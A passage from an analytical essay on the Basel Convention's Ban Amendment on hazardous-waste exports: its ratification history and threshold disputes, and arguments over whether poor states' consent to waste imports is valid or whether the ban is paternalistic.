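According to the report, industry representatives also objected that some countries outside the OECD could recycle hazardous waste safely, and that a ban might close those countries' recycling plants and put many people out of work.

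The conference adopted the amendment as Decision III/1 by consensus, meaning that no delegation forced a vote, though not every delegation agreed. Russia immediately declared that it could not accept the amendment and did not consider itself bound by it, because the text was much broader than the one circulated beforehand and there had been too little time to consider it. Canada accepted the ban on exports for final disposal but said it could not consider ratifying until technical experts had clarified which recyclable materials the ban covered. Australia set a similar condition, criticised the "simplistic differentiation between groups of countries" in earlier drafts, and called the result a half-measure that did nothing about poor countries' own waste. New Zealand shared these concerns.

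The experts finished their lists of hazardous and non-hazardous wastes in February 1997. Puckett complains that they had moved large scraps of lead and cadmium onto the non-hazardous list, which should have pleased the governments worried about recycling. Yet neither Canada nor Australia has ratified the amendment. Unclear definitions were probably only part of their objection, though the lists may never have satisfied them.

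### Three quarters of which parties?

The ban then took 24 years to come into force, partly because of one badly drafted phrase. Under Article 17 of the Convention, an amendment takes effect ninety days after ratification by at least three quarters of "the Parties who accepted them". The phrase could mean the states that were parties when the conference adopted the amendment, or all parties at the time of counting. Under the second reading, every new party raised the threshold.

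The parties settled how to count ratifications at their tenth conference, in Cartagena, Colombia, in October 2011. A campaigners' press release on Common Dreams (2011) credits Indonesia and Switzerland with brokering the deal. According to the Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, a running tally of ratifications, the conference chose the "fixed time" approach, which counts only ratifications by those that were parties in 1995. There were 87 of them, so the ban needed 66 ratifications. The Basel Convention secretariat's press release *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019) confirms both numbers.

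The ratification threshold depends on which parties are counted, and sources have given different figures. Puckett wrote in 1997 that the ban needed 63 ratifications, which implies 83 or 84 parties and was probably an early estimate. The Basel Action Network's table gives 87 parties in one note and 90 in another. Digital Watch's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law* reported that 75 per cent of all the Convention's parties had ratified, but only 97 of 187 had, or just over half.

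| Parties counted | Number | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Represented at the 1995 conference | 82 | 62 |
| Parties on 22 September 1995 (official count) | 87 | 66 |
| Parties on that day (campaigners' other count) | 90 | 68 |
| All parties in September 2019 | 187 | 141 |

Under the last reading the amendment would still not be in force.

The dates in the Basel Action Network's table support the official figure. In a 2019 decision published by the Basel Convention, the parties noted at their fourteenth conference that the ban needed only two more ratifications from states of the 1995 group. Saint Kitts and Nevis ratified on 29 August and Croatia on 6 September, and the ban came into force ninety days later, on 5 December. Croatia's ratification was the 97th overall and the 66th that counted. Most of the other 31 came from states that had joined the Convention too late to count.

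But drafting explains only some of the delay. Puckett wrote that Norway and all 15 members of the European Union had ratified by October 1997, making 16 ratifications. The table shows seven by then, one of them from the Union as a body. Even committed supporters were slow. Germany ratified in 2002, France in 2003, Italy in 2009 and Greece in 2010.

Going by the same dates, 49 of the 1995 parties had ratified before the 2011 Cartagena meeting, and 17 more had to follow. Sixteen of those 17 were outside Annex VII, including Côte d'Ivoire, Peru, Iran and South Africa. After 2011, the ban's entry into force therefore depended mostly on governments on which it would impose no duty. They may have seen little reason to hurry, because ratifying gave them no new rights either. Many had already banned imports under their own law.

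### Who has ratified, and what follows

By mid-2026, according to InforMEA, 103 states and the European Union had accepted the amendment, for a total of 104 parties. The Convention has 191. Every EU member and the United Kingdom have ratified the amendment. Seven OECD members have not: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States.

Older lists of countries that have not ratified the amendment are out of date. The Basel Action Network's *Long Awaited Global Ban on Exporting Hazardous Waste to Developing Countries* (2019), published on the day the ban took effect, also named Mexico and Brazil, which ratified in 2022 and 2023 respectively. Mexico's ratification mattered more for the trade because, as an OECD member, Mexico must now stop exporting hazardous waste to countries not on the amendment's list. Brazil is not on that list, so the amendment itself requires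 nothing of it.

India, Russia, the Philippines and Senegal have not ratified the ban either. Of the five developing countries that Puckett describes as wholly or partly wavering in 1995, only Brazil has joined. Guinea-Bissau, the country of the $600 million contract, is a party to the Convention but has not accepted the ban.

Listed exporting states weaken the ban when they do not ratify it, but whether the receiving state has ratified makes no difference. A German firm therefore may not send hazardous waste to the Philippines, although the Philippines has never accepted the amendment. Japan has not ratified, so a Japanese firm may send such waste there if the Philippine government consents and the shipment meets the other 1989 rules.

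| Exporter | Position | Hazardous waste going to a state outside Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Listed, has ratified | Must forbid the export, even if the importer agrees |
| Japan | Listed, has not ratified | 1989 rules: the importer's consent and the exporter's own duties |
| India | Not listed | 1989 rules, and ratifying would change nothing |
| United States | Listed, but not a party to the Convention | The ban does not apply, but a receiving party needs a special agreement with the United States |

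Setiawan's doctoral thesis, *The Basel Convention as an Evolving Treaty Regime* (2022), describes what has changed for officials in the first row. They could previously pass a notification straight to the proposed importer. Now they must first check whether the destination is on the list, and if it is not, the procedure ends. Setiawan thinks a rule based on groups of countries may be less open to error and misconduct than a separate judgement on every contract.

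Australia and New Zealand have not ratified the amendment but have accepted a narrower ban. As parties to the Waigani Convention, they may not send hazardous waste to the Pacific island states it protects, although they may still send it to Asia if the importing government consents. Canada promised in 1995 not to authorise exports for final disposal outside the OECD, or exports for recycling to countries that prohibit such imports. That was a statement of policy, which a later government could change more easily than it could leave a treaty.

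The United States is still not a party to the Convention itself. It signed in 1990, and the Senate approved ratification by unanimous consent in 1992 (Yang and Fulton 2017). In *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes*, Yang and Fulton reject the usual explanation that partisan politics blocked the last step. They write that successive administrations believed the Environmental Protection Agency lacked the power to carry out some of the treaty's duties, and that the State Department told the Senate it would not ratify until Congress passed a law granting that power. Yang and Fulton, both former senior lawyers at the agency, argue that the president already has enough authority. They urged ratification before the Ban Amendment took effect, because it would be more complicated afterwards. The amendment took effect in 2019.

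### Can an Article 11 agreement get round the ban?

The Convention generally forbids parties to trade hazardous waste with non-parties. Article 11 makes an exception for separate agreements between states if their terms are no less environmentally sound than the Convention's. Such an agreement allows a party to lawfully take waste from the United States, which is a non-party. It is disputed whether a state that has accepted the ban could use one to export to an unlisted country.

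Australia raised the issue minutes after the conference adopted the amendment. Its delegate said that Article 11 let willing countries make such agreements and that the new text did not remove that right. South Korea and New Zealand also stressed the importance of such agreements. Puckett also attributes Australia's claim to Canada, but the Canadian statement printed in the report does not mention Article 11. Australia's argument has some force, because the amendment left Article 11 unchanged and the parties could have added an explicit exclusion.

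The European Commission took the opposite view. Ludwig Krämer, who headed its waste policy unit, told the secretariat in a February 1996 letter quoted by Puckett that such agreements would circumvent Article 4A and were "not acceptable from a legal point of view". Puckett adds that negotiators had repeatedly rejected such a loophole in 1994 and 1995. Setiawan's further reason is that an Article 11 agreement must meet the standard of environmentally sound management, and the new preamble's warning about exports to developing countries makes that harder, at least where one of the states has accepted the ban.

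The case against the loophole looks stronger. Article 4A requires listed parties to prohibit "all" such movements, and an exception for any two governments that agree on a shipment would restore the consent rule that the amendment replaced. The question has mattered little in practice. The governments that defended Article 11 in 1995 have not ratified the amendment, so the ban does not bind them. The European Union is bound, but it rejected the argument.

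Changing what counts as waste, or which treaty covers it, may be an easier way around the ban. In 2019 the Basel Action Network accused electronics manufacturers of lobbying to exempt broken devices from the waste rules if someone declared them repairable. It made a similar complaint about the shipping industry, whose preferred treaty on ship recycling, the Hong Kong Convention, came into force in 2025. Old ships often contain hazardous materials, and many are broken up on South Asian beaches. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 June 2026* (2026) describes a revived debate over whether the Basel parties should let the Hong Kong Convention take the lead on these ships or keep applying both treaties. If the Hong Kong Convention takes the lead, a European owner might lawfully send a ship for breaking to a country where the ban now forbids its export. The parties next meet in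 Panama in 2027.

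## What exactly is supposed to be wrong with a poor state's consent?

The Ban Amendment stops shipments that the importing government wants and in which the exporting government has found no fault. If the reason for stopping them is that the importing government's consent is worth little, the argument needs four premises:

1. A government's consent matters because it shows that the people who will live with the waste accept it, or at least that the deal is good for them.
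2. In many poor states, pressure, ignorance, weak capacity or corruption keeps consent from showing this.
3. Nobody can reliably tell the sound consents from the defective ones before the waste moves.
4. Stopping the good shipments does less harm than letting the bad ones through.

A ban on every shipment follows only if all four hold. The scandals of the 1980s bear mainly on the premise about the defects.

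Consent can matter as permission and as evidence, and a defect may undermine one without the other. A landowner who lets a neighbour dump rubble in his field has given permission, so he has no complaint when it arrives. If he agreed for $20, his consent is also evidence that he probably values the money more than he minds the rubble. A government's consent to waste is weaker on both counts, because the people who live near the waste are not the ones who agreed to it.

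### Pressure

The claim about pressure is that a government in desperate need of money has no real choice. But lacking a good alternative does not in general void consent. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative, yet surgeons rightly act on her agreement. Consent given out of need is also still evidence of what someone prefers, because a person who picks one of three bad options shows which she thinks is least bad. Some philosophers and economists defend sweatshops on this ground, arguing that the workers know what else is available and that closing the factory takes away the option they preferred.

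An older version of the defence comes from Adam Smith, who held that wages tend to rise to make up for the hardship of a job. On that view, whoever takes the higher wage has accepted the danger. Critics of hazardous exports answer that the argument holds only where workers could find a safer job. Where half the workforce is unemployed, an employer need not pay extra for danger, and we can learn little from the wage about how workers rate the risk.

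The remaining complaint is mostly about price. EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers' Principle* (2013) credits the economist Joan Martinez-Alier with the phrase "the poor sell cheap". He was referring to a 1991 memo in which Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, recommended putting pollution that damages health in the country with the lowest wages, because he measured its cost by the earnings that sick people lose. Lipman notes in the law article *Trade in Hazardous Waste* that Summers and the Bank later retracted the statements. Martinez-Alier's point does not depend on the memo, because a low price may reflect the seller's poverty and not how much harm the waste will do.

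A deal on such terms can be exploitative even though the consent is real. The trader pays $40 a tonne for something worth $200 to him because the seller cannot hold out for more. The philosopher Satz (2023) lists the international trade in toxic waste and price gouging in disaster areas as examples of markets where one side has far more power than the other.

If the trouble is bargaining power, the obvious remedy is money, through a better price, debt relief or aid. *Noxious Markets*, a chapter in Satz's book on the subject, describes the usual default for dealing with market problems as redistributing income while leaving the market open. Satz does not think this is always enough, but according to a Carnegie Council review, she also does not conclude that a market should be illegal just because it is noxious. She first looks for ways to strengthen the weaker party. The ban gives the weaker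 party no money. Guinea-Bissau's government needed funds as badly after the $600 million contract fell through as before.

The argument from pressure supports prohibition better when several poor states compete. Ajibo (2016) argues in *Transboundary hazardous wastes and environmental justice* that competition for foreign revenue pushes governments to accept waste they cannot manage. If Benin refuses, the trader can go to Guinea-Bissau, and each government knows this when it names its price. A rule that nobody may accept the waste then helps all of them to refuse, much as a minimum wage helps workers who would otherwise undercut one another. Importing states can make such a rule themselves, as the African states did at Bamako, but it fails if one neighbour stays out. They therefore have a reason to want exporters bound as well, which the G77 demanded in 1994.

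The comparison with patients and workers is also limited, because they risk their own health, while a minister who signs a waste contract risks other people's. Even if need excuses the minister, the residents have not agreed to the risk.

### Ignorance

Ignorance is the least controversial of the four defects. If a surgeon hides the risk of an operation, the patient has not consented to that risk. Ignorance undermines consent to a waste shipment only if the importing government misunderstood the risk and had no practical way of finding out. The exporter may lie, as the crew of the *Khian Sea* did to Haiti, though the 1989 rules already make such a shipment illegal. The exporter may tell the truth to an office that cannot interpret it. Or neither side may know the risk, because a landfill can take decades to leak. In that case no country, rich or poor, could have given fully informed consent.

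Governments tried to remedy uninformed consent with better information before the Basel Convention. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that half a dozen American laws already required that importing governments be notified, or give their express consent, before firms exported certain products banned or restricted in the United States. The OECD had just issued guidelines asking for notice of hazardous waste shipments. The magazine called such measures only a partial answer for developing countries.

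Like Cox, Gutierrez (2014) points out in *International Environmental Justice on Hold* that the Convention's consent procedure does not require anyone to check the receiving plant independently. An exporting state also cannot assume that the plant follows the Convention's guidelines, which are optional. Gutierrez founded a campaign group that supports the ban, but anyone can confirm this criticism from the treaty text.

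Instead of a total ban, Ajibo would close the information gap by raising prior informed consent to the standard of an environmental impact assessment, a formal study of a project's likely effects before approval. One good study could cover years of battery scrap going to the same smelter, but few exporters would pay for a study of a single load of mixed chemical drums. Ignorance justifies prohibition only where usable information would cost more to supply than the shipment is worth, or where the office receiving that information could not act on it.

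### Weak capacity

A government may consent freely, honestly and with an understanding of the risk, yet accept conditions that nobody in the country can carry out. Its consent is then sound, strictly speaking, and the failure comes later, when the disposer leaves out the landfill's lining and no inspector visits. Lipman argues that the consent procedure gives developing countries little protection because they often lack the infrastructure to monitor waste imports.

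Rich countries have refused hazards on similar grounds. In 1985 a scientific committee of the European Commission called certain growth hormones for cattle safe if farmers injected them in the earlobe, kept to a set dose and waited ninety days before selling the animals. The Council of Ministers rejected the hormones because it thought nobody could enforce those conditions. British farm workers objected similarly to the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, which a government committee considered safe when workers used it properly. Their union replied that a labourer with broken protective equipment was often in no position to refuse to spray.

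Recycling hazardous waste takes more capacity than it seems to. The Basel Action Network's *The Basel Ban Amendment* (2000), a paper written for a meeting of the Convention's technical and legal experts, quotes an OECD study on filter dust, the fine residue that factories catch before it leaves the chimney. Recyclers typically extract only 10 to 20 per cent of it. The rest often remains hazardous and goes to landfill in the importing country, so a government that consents to recycling filter dust also needs a safe landfill. The paper adds that 133 of the 1,194 worst toxic sites on the American clean-up list in 1998 were or had been hazardous waste recycling plants. This shows that recycling can go badly wrong even in a rich country, though we can't tell how often without knowing the total number of plants.

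The direct remedies are training, equipment and paid inspectors, and Ajibo asks for far more money and technical help of this kind. These take years to put in place, while waste can arrive by ship in weeks, so a ban makes sense as a stopgap. But that reason doesn't apply to a plant that can already handle the waste. An independent inspection could show whether a plant can do so, but a government's willingness to import does not.

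### Corruption

A bribed official's signature is neither the people's permission nor evidence about their interests, but the problem is wider than bribery. Satz describes agency in a market as weak when people make deals for others, or deals that affect others, without those others taking part. Governments routinely make such deals. Thomas Pogge, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), objects that other states let whoever rules a country borrow in its name and sell its natural resources, however that person came to power. The citizens then owe the debts and lose the resources. Leif Wenar, in *Blood Oil* (2016), compares buying oil from a dictator with buying stolen goods, since a country's oil belongs to its people. In his view, a sale can count as theirs only if they can find out about it and object safely.

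Their cases concern rulers who sell a country's resources, whereas a ruler who accepts waste sells foreigners the right to leave something harmful behind. But the same reasoning applies. If a dictator cannot validly sell his people's oil, he cannot validly sell the use of their groundwater as a dump. Benin's government allegedly chose Abomey as a waste site because the opposition lived there. If so, its consent would fail Wenar's test even if no official took any money.

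This argument is hard to limit to waste. If unaccountable rulers cannot bind their people to a waste contract, they cannot bind them to a loan, a mining concession or an arms purchase either. Pogge and Wenar accept much of that conclusion. Most governments do not, so a government that bans waste exports to a dictatorship but buys its oil needs another reason to treat the two differently. One reason may be that the harm from waste is permanent.

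The ban also doesn't divide countries by how accountable their governments are. Uruguay is outside Annex VII, so the ban covers hazardous waste sent there from Annex VII countries, but it is a stable democracy whose citizens can read about a waste contract and vote against the ministers who signed it. Suitable remedies for corruption are publishing every notification and reply, requiring parliamentary approval, and prosecuting those who pay bribes as well as those who take them. Prohibition is appropriate where the ruler would block all of these.

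### What treaty law counts as invalid consent

International law has its own list of defects in consent, in the *Vienna Convention* on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs treaties between states. A ministry's written consent to a load of batteries is not a treaty, and neither is the contract between the exporter and the smelter, so the comparison is only an analogy. It is still useful because the drafters had to decide which weaknesses in a state's consent should release it from a promise.

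| Defect | Nearest ground in the Vienna Convention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Threat or use of force in breach of the UN Charter (Article 52) | The treaty is void |
| Ignorance | Error about an essential fact (Article 48), or fraud by another negotiating state (Article 49) | The state may invoke it to invalidate its consent |
| Weak capacity | None | The treaty stands |
| Corruption | Corruption of its representative by another negotiating state (Article 50) | The state may invoke it to invalidate its consent |

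Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can challenge the validity of its consent only on the grounds the Convention lists, and poverty is not one of them. At the Vienna conference, a group of mostly developing states tried to have "force" in Article 52 include economic and political pressure. The conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration but left the article unchanged. Even their proposal concerned pressure by one state on another, so it would not have covered a government that was simply short of money.

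The other grounds are also narrow. A state cannot plead error if its own conduct contributed to the mistake or if the circumstances should have warned it. By analogy, a ministry that received an accurate description of the waste and never read it would have a poor case. The rule on corruption covers bribes that come directly or indirectly from another negotiating state, but in the waste scandals the money came from private traders. Under Article 45, a state that learns of the error, fraud or bribery and carries on anyway loses the right to invoke it.

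The drafters had good reason not to make poverty a ground for invalidating consent. If poverty could void a state's promises, nobody could rely on the promises of poor states, which would then find it harder to borrow or trade. Treaty law also respects the wronged state more than the ban does, because the state itself decides whether to invoke the defect in its consent, except in cases of coercion or conflict with the most basic norms of international law. Under Article 4A, the exporting government must stop the shipment whatever the importing state thinks of its own consent.

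That difference has a practical reason. A state that escapes a bad treaty can usually stop performing it, but withdrawing consent to a waste import doesn't remove waste that is already buried. Later remedies are therefore less useful for waste than for most promises, which makes a preventive rule easier to defend, though not necessarily for every shipment.

### A deal that pays its signatories

An invented example shows how a government can agree to a deal that leaves its country worse off. A factory in a rich country has 10,000 tonnes of solvent sludge, which would cost $250 a tonne to dispose of safely at home. A trader offers to send it to a poor country for $100 a tonne, made up of $60 for freight and a $40 fee, which would save the factory $150 a tonne. The poor country's treasury gets $25 of the fee, and the officials who sign get $15. The sludge ends up in an unlined pit and over the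 years costs the people nearby $90 a tonne in illness, spoiled wells and lost crops.

The factory saves $1.5 million. The officials make $150,000 and the treasury $250,000, but the residents lose $900,000, so the country is $500,000 worse off even though its government consented.

The result depends on the harm, so the table varies only the harm. All amounts are in dollars per tonne, and the country's result includes the officials' share.

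| Harm to residents | Officials | Importing country | Factory | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +15 | +20 | +150 | +170 |
| 90 | +15 | −50 | +150 | +100 |
| 220 | +15 | −180 | +150 | −30 |

The officials gain the same $15 in every row, so they would sign all three deals, and an outsider cannot tell from the signature how much harm a deal does. Corruption therefore makes consent unreliable as evidence, but it does not make the shipment bad. When the harm is $20 a tonne, a bribed official approves a deal that leaves his country better off.

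The result also does not depend on a bribe, because an honest ministry that counts only revenue signs all three if the whole $40 goes to the treasury. The governments in Papua New Guinea that were to receive a fee on every tonne had that incentive.

In the middle row, either a ban or compensation could protect the residents. The factory could pay them $100 a tonne instead of paying the government $40, and still save $90. The residents would come out $10 ahead. A ban would prevent their $90 loss but also rule out this better deal, which is possible only if someone can estimate the harm beforehand and get the money to the right people. If the harm is $220, no payment works, because the factory saves only $190 before paying any fee and wouldn't offer more than that.

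Much also depends on how illness is valued in money. Suppose all of the $220 in harm is illness, valued at the factory workers' wages, and local wages are a tenth as high. If we instead count lost local earnings, as the Summers memo did, the harm falls to $22. The shipment then moves from the bottom row almost to the top one, although the same people fall just as ill. People who reject this method will find many more bad consents than people who accept it, even if they agree on the medical facts.

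### From some bad consents to a ban on all

Suppose that some consents are like the top row and gain the importing country $20 a tonne, while others are like the middle row and cost it $50 a tonne. If a share *p* of the tonnage is bad, letting everything through brings the country an average of 20 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* dollars a tonne. That is negative once *p* exceeds two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. So when a bad shipment does more harm than a good one does good, defenders of the ban need to show only that a substantial minority of consents are defective.

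This shows only that a ban can be better than letting everything in, but it also has to be better than checking shipments. Suppose half the tonnage is bad, and a check costing $2 a tonne stops 80 per cent of the bad shipments and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the good ones. For each tonne offered, the good shipments that pass bring in $9, the bad ones that pass cost the country $5, and the check costs $2, so the country gains $2. Under a ban it would gain nothing. If the check stops only 60 per cent of the bad shipments, the country loses $3 a tonne and a ban is better. With these figures, the check has to stop more than 72 per cent of the bad shipments to be better than a ban. The dispute about "ban them all" is largely about how good a check poor countries and their trading partners could actually run.

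There are reasons to doubt that a poor state can check what it consents to import. *Transboundary Movement of Waste*, an economic model of trade in second-hand goods between a rich North and a poorer South, includes firms that can illegally mix useless waste with reusable goods when monitoring is imperfect. The papers for a good load and a bad one look alike, so an inspector has to open the containers to tell them apart. Even the well-equipped port of Amsterdam, which analysed residue from the *Probo Koala* in 2006, still let the ship go.

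But a foreign smelter is easier to judge than a ship, because it stays in one place and an inspector paid by the exporting state can visit it, test the soil and take blood samples from the workers. The importing state has no deadline for its reply, and the waste can stay in the exporter's yard meanwhile. So for planned shipments to a known plant, the premise that nobody can tell good consents from bad "in time" depends on the cost of checking and the honesty of the people involved, rather than on time. The premise is much stronger for one-off loads, where the trader picks the destination at the last moment.

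The Basel Action Network gives another reason for not letting governments that want hazardous waste join Annex VII or opt out of the ban. It argues that "an 'opt-out' ban is not a ban at all", that the criteria for leaving would be unenforceable, and that rich states would press poor ones to leave. If need or bribery can invalidate consent to a shipment, it can also invalidate a government's decision to leave the ban. This is a good objection to letting states leave by simple declaration, but it has less force against a procedure in which independent inspectors approve particular plants, unless the inspectors would also give in to pressure. The campaigners assume that such criteria would fail, without testing this.

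### Reasons for the ban that do not need invalid consent

The amendment does not state any of these objections to a poor state's consent. The new preamble paragraph in the Basel Convention's 1995 decision gives only one reason, the "high risk" of unsound management, and does not mention consent, bribery or poverty. Weak capacity fits that reason well because it concerns a state's ability to manage waste. Corruption and pressure are relevant only if they lead to bad management.

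The Basel Action Network reads the preamble as a statement about exporters. It stresses that the high risk attaches to the "transboundary movement", which the exporting state starts. It also argues that if the parties had worried chiefly about poor countries' disposal plants, the amendment would have stopped trade between two unlisted states, which it does not restrict. In its account, the ban rests mainly on three duties from Article 4 of the Convention. Each state must minimize its production of hazardous waste, have adequate disposal facilities within its own borders as far as possible, and minimize waste movements. The Network calls the importing country's capacity "really secondary" and says the duties would remain even if every country had the same technology.

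Cheap disposal abroad weakens the duty to produce less waste. In the example, exporting cuts the factory's cost of disposing of a tonne of sludge from $250 to $100. A cleaner process that prevents the sludge for $150 a tonne would therefore save the factory money only if it could not export. This argument does not depend on any fault in the importing government, whose consent may be free, informed and honest.

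But the duties are looser than the campaigners suggest. States must keep disposal at home "to the extent possible", and must minimise movements only as far as is consistent with "environmentally sound and efficient management", so they may use a foreign plant that does the job better or more cheaply. And if the ban's only purpose were to make states deal with their own waste, it should also stop Germany from sending waste to France, yet trade between listed states continues. The Basel Action Network replies that the ban targets the flows most likely to be driven by price. That is a reasonable priority, but it makes the poverty of the destination part of the argument again, as do the words "especially to developing countries" in the preamble.

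Many people think that those who produce waste have a duty to deal with it, whether or not another country consents to take it. *Joanne Linnerooth-Bayer looks at whether risk can be traded globally* reports a survey in Austria in which 84 per cent of respondents opposed shipping waste to the country's eastern neighbours, even if the importing country consented and was compensated, and even if the deal could lower public risk. Their most common reason was that Austrians should deal with their own waste. The survey covers only one rich country, and the respondents' opinions may be mistaken, but it does show that a sounder consent procedure would not have satisfied most of them.

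Economists can also reach a case for limiting the trade, though they start with a presumption in its favour. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013), in *Waste of Effort*, note that badly handled waste mostly pollutes the country it is in. If every country regulated disposal properly, trade in waste would be as efficient as trade in anything else. Some countries cannot, and restricting trade may then be a "second-best" policy, the best one available when the ideal one is out of reach. Kellenberg and Levinson assume that this was the fundamental motive for the Convention and the ban.

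In Copeland's (1991) model, the best policy is free trade combined with taxes and rules that make firms pay for the damage their waste does. A government may be unable to achieve this, because the more it charges for legal disposal, the more firms gain by dumping illegally. It may have to set the tax too low to cover the damage, and restricting trade in waste can then leave the country better off. This can happen even if the government is honest and well informed, because it cannot detect all illegal dumping.

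Copeland shows that restrictions *can* help, but this isn't enough to justify banning all imports. A quota or a charge at the port might do better, and a state that controls its ports could impose either by itself. The argument for making exporters enforce the limit is strongest where the importing state lacks the means to monitor what comes in, as Lipman says is true of many developing countries.

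The two justifications imply different answers about when the ban should end. If rich states must deal with their own waste, the ban should remain even if plants abroad improve. If the ban makes up for weak regulation, it should stop applying to a country whose regulation becomes strong, but Annex VII does not exempt countries on that basis. Germany may still send hazardous waste to Mexico, an OECD member, if Mexico consents and the shipment meets the 1989 rules. It may not send the same waste to Singapore, which is far richer but outside the OECD.

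## Is the ban paternalistic?

Singapore objected to the ban before the parties adopted it. Greenpeace had accused Singapore of importing scrap aluminium for recycling and then dumping it. The country's environment ministry replied that it had approved the plants, that they met its standards, and that a ban on recyclable waste would hamper legitimate recycling across borders. Montgomery (1994), in *Banning Waste Exports*, cites the exchange as evidence that some states outside the OECD can look after themselves. The Ban Amendment prohibits the exporters it binds from sending hazardous waste to Singapore, even if the ministry approves.

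Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Critics say the ban does this to governments.

### A government's right to weigh the risk

Every government trades health against income. Rich ones allow coal mines, motorways and chemical works near houses without having to justify the balance to a foreign panel. In the car battery example, the African ministry knows how many people near the smelter need work, what the country pays for lead and what else it could do with the money. The exporting authority knows little of this. The ministry may still decide wrongly, but rich governments make such mistakes too, and their trading partners still respect their decisions. The ban also rejects in advance the consent of about 150 governments, including elected ones.

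A poor country may have good reasons to choose differently from a rich one. The bluntest version of this argument is in *The Lawrence Summers Memo*, a leaked World Bank text dated 12 December 1991 and signed by Summers (1991). The memo counts the cost of illness in lost wages and contains two further arguments. The first is that the initial increments of pollution do little harm, so thinly populated African countries were "vastly UNDER-polluted". The second is that people care more about a clean environment as they grow richer; for example, a one-in-a-million change in the risk of prostate cancer matters less in a country where 200 of every 1,000 children die before they are five.

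The comparison with child deaths is the best of these arguments because it does not value a poor person's life by his wage. If a waste fee would pay for vaccines and clean water, a health minister could accept a small extra cancer risk and save many lives on balance. An exporter who refuses because of the cancer risk is applying the priorities of a country where few children die. But the argument fails if the officials who approve the imports keep the fee. The argument that pollution does less harm when spread thinly suits smog better than waste, since a drum of solvent leaking beside a well does concentrated harm even in a sparsely populated country.

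Summers signed the memo, but Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) reports that Lant Pritchett, a young economist who worked for him, wrote it, and that the passage came from a seven-page critique of a draft Bank report on trade. The draft claimed that free trade would necessarily bring environmental benefits to developing countries. Pritchett doubted the evidence, and added as an "ironic aside" that if dumping pollutants on poor countries really raised world welfare, the Bank ought to endorse it. He says somebody later cut the memo down to the sentences on pollution, and that this one-page version reached *The Economist*. Summers later told the *New Yorker* that the memo's basic sentiment was "obviously all wrong".

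The memo does little to support governments that want others to respect their decisions. In it, an economist in Washington compares wages to work out where pollution should go, without mentioning those governments' consent. That reasoning threatened Suriname's ability to decide for itself, as it did when it refused two million tons of contaminated waste after a public debate, as much as the ban threatens Singapore's.

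Pritchett's closing remark is harder to dismiss. He observed that objections based on rights, morality or missing markets could be turned against every World Bank proposal for liberalisation. Supporters of the ban face the same problem, because their objections could also be turned against loans and mining concessions. They can answer that buried waste is permanent, but that is a weaker reason to ban exports to a smelter than to a landfill.

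### "Environmental nannies"

Montgomery, who then taught environmental policy in Hong Kong, considered the 1994 conference decision inconsequential. He was writing before the parties turned it into an amendment. The decision was not strictly binding, and the frauds that Greenpeace publicised were already illegal. The lawful trade was also small. Less than half of 1 per cent of industrialised countries' hazardous waste crossed a border, and at least 80 to 90 per cent of those exports went from one OECD country to another.

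He thought that tightening the ban would do harm. Governments that relied on exporters to protect them might not bother to train their own inspectors. He compared waste with drugs, arguing that a legal trade is easier to monitor than an illegal one. Worst of all, rich countries would become "environmental nannies", making decisions that affect other countries' economies as well as their environments. He conceded that it might be better to ban exports only to states with inadequate plants, but argued that nobody has the authority to judge which plants are adequate. He therefore settled on self-determination, with "each state, or each community within a state" deciding for itself.

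Montgomery's complaint that the 1994 decision was paternalistic fits badly with his claim that it changed nothing, because a ban that changes nothing cannot take away much freedom. He would presumably answer that the 1994 decision was harmless but a binding one would not be, and the parties adopted a binding one eighteen months later. He also misread the decision, thinking that the option of importing listed wastes for recycling began at the end of 1997, when it actually ended then. The decision was therefore stricter than he thought, which strengthens his complaint of paternalism but weakens his claim that nothing had changed.

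Keeping the 1989 rules instead of adopting the ban would also have been paternalistic. Because those rules gave exporting states their own duty to refuse bad shipments, an official in Bonn could in effect judge a smelter in another country inadequate. Some governments may find that more insulting than a general ban, which doesn't involve judging their particular smelter.

Sovereignty also gives a government fewer rights than his argument requires. A government may refuse foreign waste, but it has no right to receive it, and Germany does not need Singapore's permission to ban German firms from exporting something. Such a ban can be lawful and still be insulting, especially when most of Europe joins in and gives the buyer's own welfare as the reason.

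Montgomery's phrase about communities creates a further difficulty for him, because if each community may decide, a ministry in the capital cannot decide for the people beside the smelter. Overriding the ministry to protect those residents is paternalistic towards them only if they wanted the waste. The charge of paternalism is therefore most serious where residents understand the risk and want the smelter.

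### Batteries and the Philippines

Old car batteries are the usual test case, because almost everyone agrees that somebody should recycle them. In March 1994 Greenpeace claimed that American car batteries were poisoning lead workers overseas. The American battery industry replied that 96 per cent of the battery lead available in the United States was recycled there. This does not answer the complaint, because a small share of American scrap could be a large share of one foreign smelter's supply. Montgomery adds that a union had accused an American lead recycler of failing to protect its workers, so a smelter is not safe just because it is in an OECD country.

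He also points out that dangerous plants mostly treat material from their own country, which supporters of the ban tend to overlook. For example, he says that a South African mercury plant where two workers died would have gone on polluting without any foreign waste until the government acted. Similarly, a country with cars has dead batteries whether or not it imports more. A smelter that imports enough scrap to run at full capacity may be able to afford filters that a smaller one cannot, and then treat the country's own batteries more cleanly too. Malaysia considered importing its neighbours' chemical waste for a similar reason, to make fuller use of a treatment plant it was building with a Danish firm, but dropped the idea when environmental groups objected. However, importing more scrap may equally poison more workers if nobody makes the owner buy the filters.

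Filipinos disagreed among themselves about the ban. Marcoux and Urpelainen (2012), in *Capacity, not constraints*, report that a 2006 trade agreement with Japan cut Philippine tariffs on imported hazardous waste. Environmental groups there demanded that the government ratify the Ban Amendment, but it chose not to. The disagreement predated the trade agreement. Montgomery interviewed a campaigner from a Philippine environmental group who had sat on her government's delegation at the 1994 conference. Her group wanted a South-East Asian treaty like the African import ban.

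Whether outsiders "respect the Philippines' answer" or support the ban, they are therefore taking a side between the government and some of its own citizens. I think the government has the better claim, since it holds elections and the campaigners could try to vote it out. That reasoning depends on Philippine democracy and would not apply to a dictatorship. The ban has no effect in this case, because Japan has not ratified it either.

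### What the weakest states signed up for

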